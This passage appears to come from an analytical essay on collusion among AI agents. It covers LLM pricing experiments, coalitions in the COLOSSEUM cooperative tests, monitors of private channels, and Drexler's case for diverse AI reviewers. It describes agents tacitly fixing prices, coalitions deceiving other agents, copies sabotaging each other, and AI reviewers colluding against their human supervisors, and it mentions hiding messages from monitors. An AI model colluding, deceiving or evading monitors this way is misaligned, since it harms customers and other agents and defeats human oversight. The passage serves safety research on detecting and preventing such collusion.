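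Customers in this market have preferences between products, so a seller that cuts its price doesn't attract all of them. A seller that drops its price from 2.05 to 1.50 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 for one round, but would then earn 0.08 a round once competition returned. The threat of competition deters this particular cut if δ is at least (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54, compared with 0.75 for four sellers in the simple model.

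Lee measured collusion by profit, with 0% for competitive profits and 100% for the highest joint profit. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Sellers | Collusion | Average of the matching single-model markets | Runs with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 79% | – | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 72% | – | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 24% | – | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −15% | – | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 92% | 76% | 20 |
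| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 73% | 48% | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 33% | 52% | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | 40% | 5 |

The average price in the GPT markets was 2.62, so high that many customers bought nothing. Customers would have been better off with a perfect cartel, so GPT's negative figure doesn't mean that they got a bargain.

Mixing models made no reliable difference overall. Markets with Gemini and Claude sellers were more collusive than markets with either model alone. Markets with one seller of each kind were much less collusive, but they all included a GPT seller, and prices rarely settled in any market with GPT. None of the seven differences between mixed and single-model markets remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for multiple comparisons. Lee also cites a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who found that pairs of models from different companies colluded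 about as much as pairs of copies.

Other differences between sellers had clearer effects. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices were 22% above the competitive level with two identical sellers, but 10% above it when one seller cared only about immediate profits. They were 7% above it when one seller had less information about its competitor's past prices, and between 2% and 8% above it when one seller was a simple learning program. Prices were still 21% above the competitive level when a larger model was paired with a smaller one, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Different goals and information therefore seem to disrupt collusion more than a different size or manufacturer does.

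It is unclear whether telling agents not to collude helps. Keppo and colleagues report that agents running GPT-5 mini responded to such an instruction, while Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a ban in the prompt didn't reduce collusion but outside enforcement did.

Some of the high prices Lee found look more like the result of sellers behaving alike than of tacit collusion. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini sellers answered a new undercut with a cut of their own only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets stayed at 3.00, every seller's opening price. Each seller earned less than half its competitive profit at that price, so sellers that were good at colluding would have left it.

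Yet the sellers did react to each other. In the early rounds, Gemini and Claude sellers cut their prices about half the time when a rival newly undercut them, and more than a fifth of the notes they wrote contained some form of the word "collude". These notes may not reveal the real reasons for their prices, but they suggest that the models recognised the situation.

### Copies that make the same choice

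Colluding sellers first have to arrive at a common price, and copies of the same model can do this without effort. In Lee's experiment, Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude sellers at exactly 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model.

Similarity also undermines the argument that collusion is hard for large groups. The threshold of 1 − 1/n assumes that one seller can cut its price while the others keep theirs. If the sellers are copies that always choose alike, a slight price cut by one means that they all cut, and each earns a little less than M/n that day and nothing afterwards. Keeping the price high is then better for each of them, however many there are and however little they care about the future.

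Real copies won't always choose alike. Let s be the chance that all the others cut their prices on the same day as a given seller. A cut then earns (1 − s)M + sM/n on average. If the others hold whenever that seller holds, keeping the price high is at least as good when

δ ≥ 1 − 1 / [n(1 − s) + s].

A group of n copies faces the same threshold as n(1 − s) + s independent sellers. If s is 0.99, the threshold for a thousand copies falls from 0.999 to 0.91, about the same as for eleven independent sellers.

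This doesn't establish that copies will charge high prices. An agent may treat the others' choices as fixed and conclude that cutting its price would raise its profit. Its copies will reason the same way and cut their prices too. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should treat its copies' matching choices as a reason not to cut. Copies are therefore likely to act alike, but they may all compete. In half of the markets with four DeepSeek sellers, the agents undercut each other one cent at a time until they were close to the competitive price.

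Games in which cooperating means giving something up provide more direct evidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each gains by not cooperating. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares how often 16 models cooperated with copies of themselves and with the other models. Most cooperated with copies about as often as with other models, or more often.

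Models could produce this result without recognising or favouring their copies. Some of the models in the study cooperated every time with a partner that always cooperated and far less with one that never did. Such a model will cooperate more with its copies than with some other models simply because its copies cooperate in return and those models don't. A better test would keep the partner's behaviour the same and change only whether the model is told that the partner is a copy.

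Shared weights also don't guarantee shared aims. When Anthropic gave copies of a model incompatible instructions for the same program, the copies began by sabotaging each other.

### A coalition inside a cooperative group

Collusion is harder to recognise among agents that are supposed to cooperate, because two agents making a private arrangement may just be doing their jobs. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the agents' actions with what would have been best for the whole group.

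In one of their tests, the agents represent software engineers, and each may take one task. Each agent alone knows how well each task suits it. The group scores points for completed tasks, with more for urgent ones, and loses points for effort and for duplicated tasks. Regret is the difference between the best score the group could have reached and the score it got.

Here is an invented example with three agents and three tasks. The numbers are the points each agent would contribute.

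| Agent | Repair a bug | Test the program | Write the manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 9 |

The group does best if A repairs the bug, B tests the program and C writes the manual, for a total of 6 + 5 + 9 = 20 points. But suppose A and B care only about their own points. They agree that A will do the testing and B will write the manual, which leaves the repair to C. A and B now have 13 points between them instead of 11, while C has 1 instead of 9. The total is 14, so the regret is 6.

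A and B have to do this together, because if A alone switched to testing, it would duplicate B's task. They also have to keep C away from the manual, perhaps by claiming it first or by telling C that another agent is better at it.

Nakamura and colleagues also measure whether the coalition gains at the others' expense. For each agent, they calculate how many more points it could have had by changing only its own choice. They average this shortfall separately for coalition members and for everyone else, and call the difference the coalition advantage. This measure can miss the harm in the example. If an agent loses more than eight points for duplicating a task, C has no better choice left once the other two have chosen. Its shortfall is then zero, and so is the coalition advantage, which is why the group's regret is important to look at as well.

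### Collusion without instructions, and plans that came to nothing

To test whether agents would collude, the researchers gave two randomly chosen members of a group a private channel but did not suggest using it against the others. They tested 19 models and compared each model's results with those of a group that had only a public channel. Another model rated the conversations for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

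The rating rose by an average of 0.51, which is small but statistically clear. The coalition advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, close to what chance would produce if the channel had no effect, and the average change was indistinguishable from zero. Nakamura and colleagues write in their abstract that most models tend to collude in this test, but the evidence mainly supports the weaker claim that private channels led to more talk that looked like collusion.

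Even some of that talk seems innocent. In one example, an agent tells its partner which task it is taking, explains that the task suits its skills and proposes that they avoid duplicating work, as a good colleague might. The private channel also gave the pair an extra opportunity to communicate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of more discussion.

Some models may still collude without being prompted to. In a larger follow-up with GPT-4.1 mini, the private channel did increase the coalition advantage. But the researchers chose this model because it had already shown a large effect, so they treat the result as exploratory.

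Agents colluded much more readily when their prompt told them to maximise the coalition's joint score. With this prompt, the coalition advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models, and the rating rose by at least one point for the same number.

Many coalitions nevertheless conspired in their messages but then chose tasks that didn't help them, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Lack of skill seems a better explanation than a decision not to collude, at least for Kimi K2, whose agents did hardly any better when the colluding pair could choose first, although better tasks were available. In some tests, colluders that claimed authority over the others or offered them favours ended up worse off than colluders that didn't, because both members of the coalition chose the same attractive task. The tendency to choose alike helps copies settle on a price but makes it harder for them to divide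 something up.

The damage also depends on what the coalition controls. In a simulated hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually achieved their aims, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed. When coalitions with the supply agent tried to damage the whole system, regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at most 0.09 when they tried to benefit themselves.

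A monitor that read the pair's private messages and reported any secret coordination to the whole group reduced the average coalition advantage from 3.8 to 0.4 in 40 paired runs with GPT-5.4 mini. Agents that deliberately hide messages in innocent-looking text would be harder to catch. Checking facts against a reliable record also helped. When colluders spread a false claim about when a colleague was available, 8 of 40 agents believed it, but none did once they could see the true schedule.

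### Drexler's case for many different systems

People may want advanced AI systems to check each other's work so that no one has to trust any single system. A common objection is that the systems would collude to deceive the people in charge. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that designers can readily prevent this, and he restates the conditions for doing so in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

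Drexler argues that collusion is easier when AI systems are few and similar, communicate freely, and make repeated decisions that the others can observe. It is also easier when it can succeed without everyone's participation. He recommends having many different systems propose answers while others compete to find mistakes in them. The systems should have limited contact with each other and no memory of earlier questions. A single critic that reports a deception can then be enough to expose it.

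The pricing calculation supports part of this argument. Systems that never meet again have no future profits to protect, so their discount factor is effectively zero. Even two independent sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion, so the threat of punishment can't keep such systems colluding.

The weak point is the assumption that the systems differ. Copies tend to fail together, so if one reviewer keeps quiet about a dangerous flaw, its copies may well do the same, without needing messages, memories or threats. Copies are also the cheapest way to get many reviewers, since a company can start another thousand without training a new model.

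Limiting communication can still make collusion harder for copies. Two copies can't coordinate using a fact that only one of them knows, and an agent that doesn't know what its copies have been asked can't easily give answers consistent with theirs. But the agents on OpenAI's message board in July 2026 had nearly every advantage on Drexler's list except small numbers, and they didn't need every agent to take part. Their case is more a warning about careless deployments than evidence against the design Drexler recommends.

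Some critics doubt that AI systems far more intelligent than people would avoid colluding, even if the systems differed from one another. If all of them could gain by cooperating against their human supervisors, they might find a way to do it that no designer had thought of. Drexler claims that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one that fails doesn't refute him. But experiments with present models can't rule out methods that nobody has thought of yet. Anyone relying on such an arrangement would need strong evidence that theirs prevents collusion.

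The pricing experiments suggest that buying models from several companies isn't enough to prevent collusion among current agents. The reviewers should also have different information and an incentive to expose each other's mistakes. A copy can still be a useful reviewer, as the monitor in the task experiment was. It ran the same model as the agents it reported, but they weren't trying to deceive it. When a risky action needs several independent approvals, it would be safer to count all copies of one model as a single reviewer.
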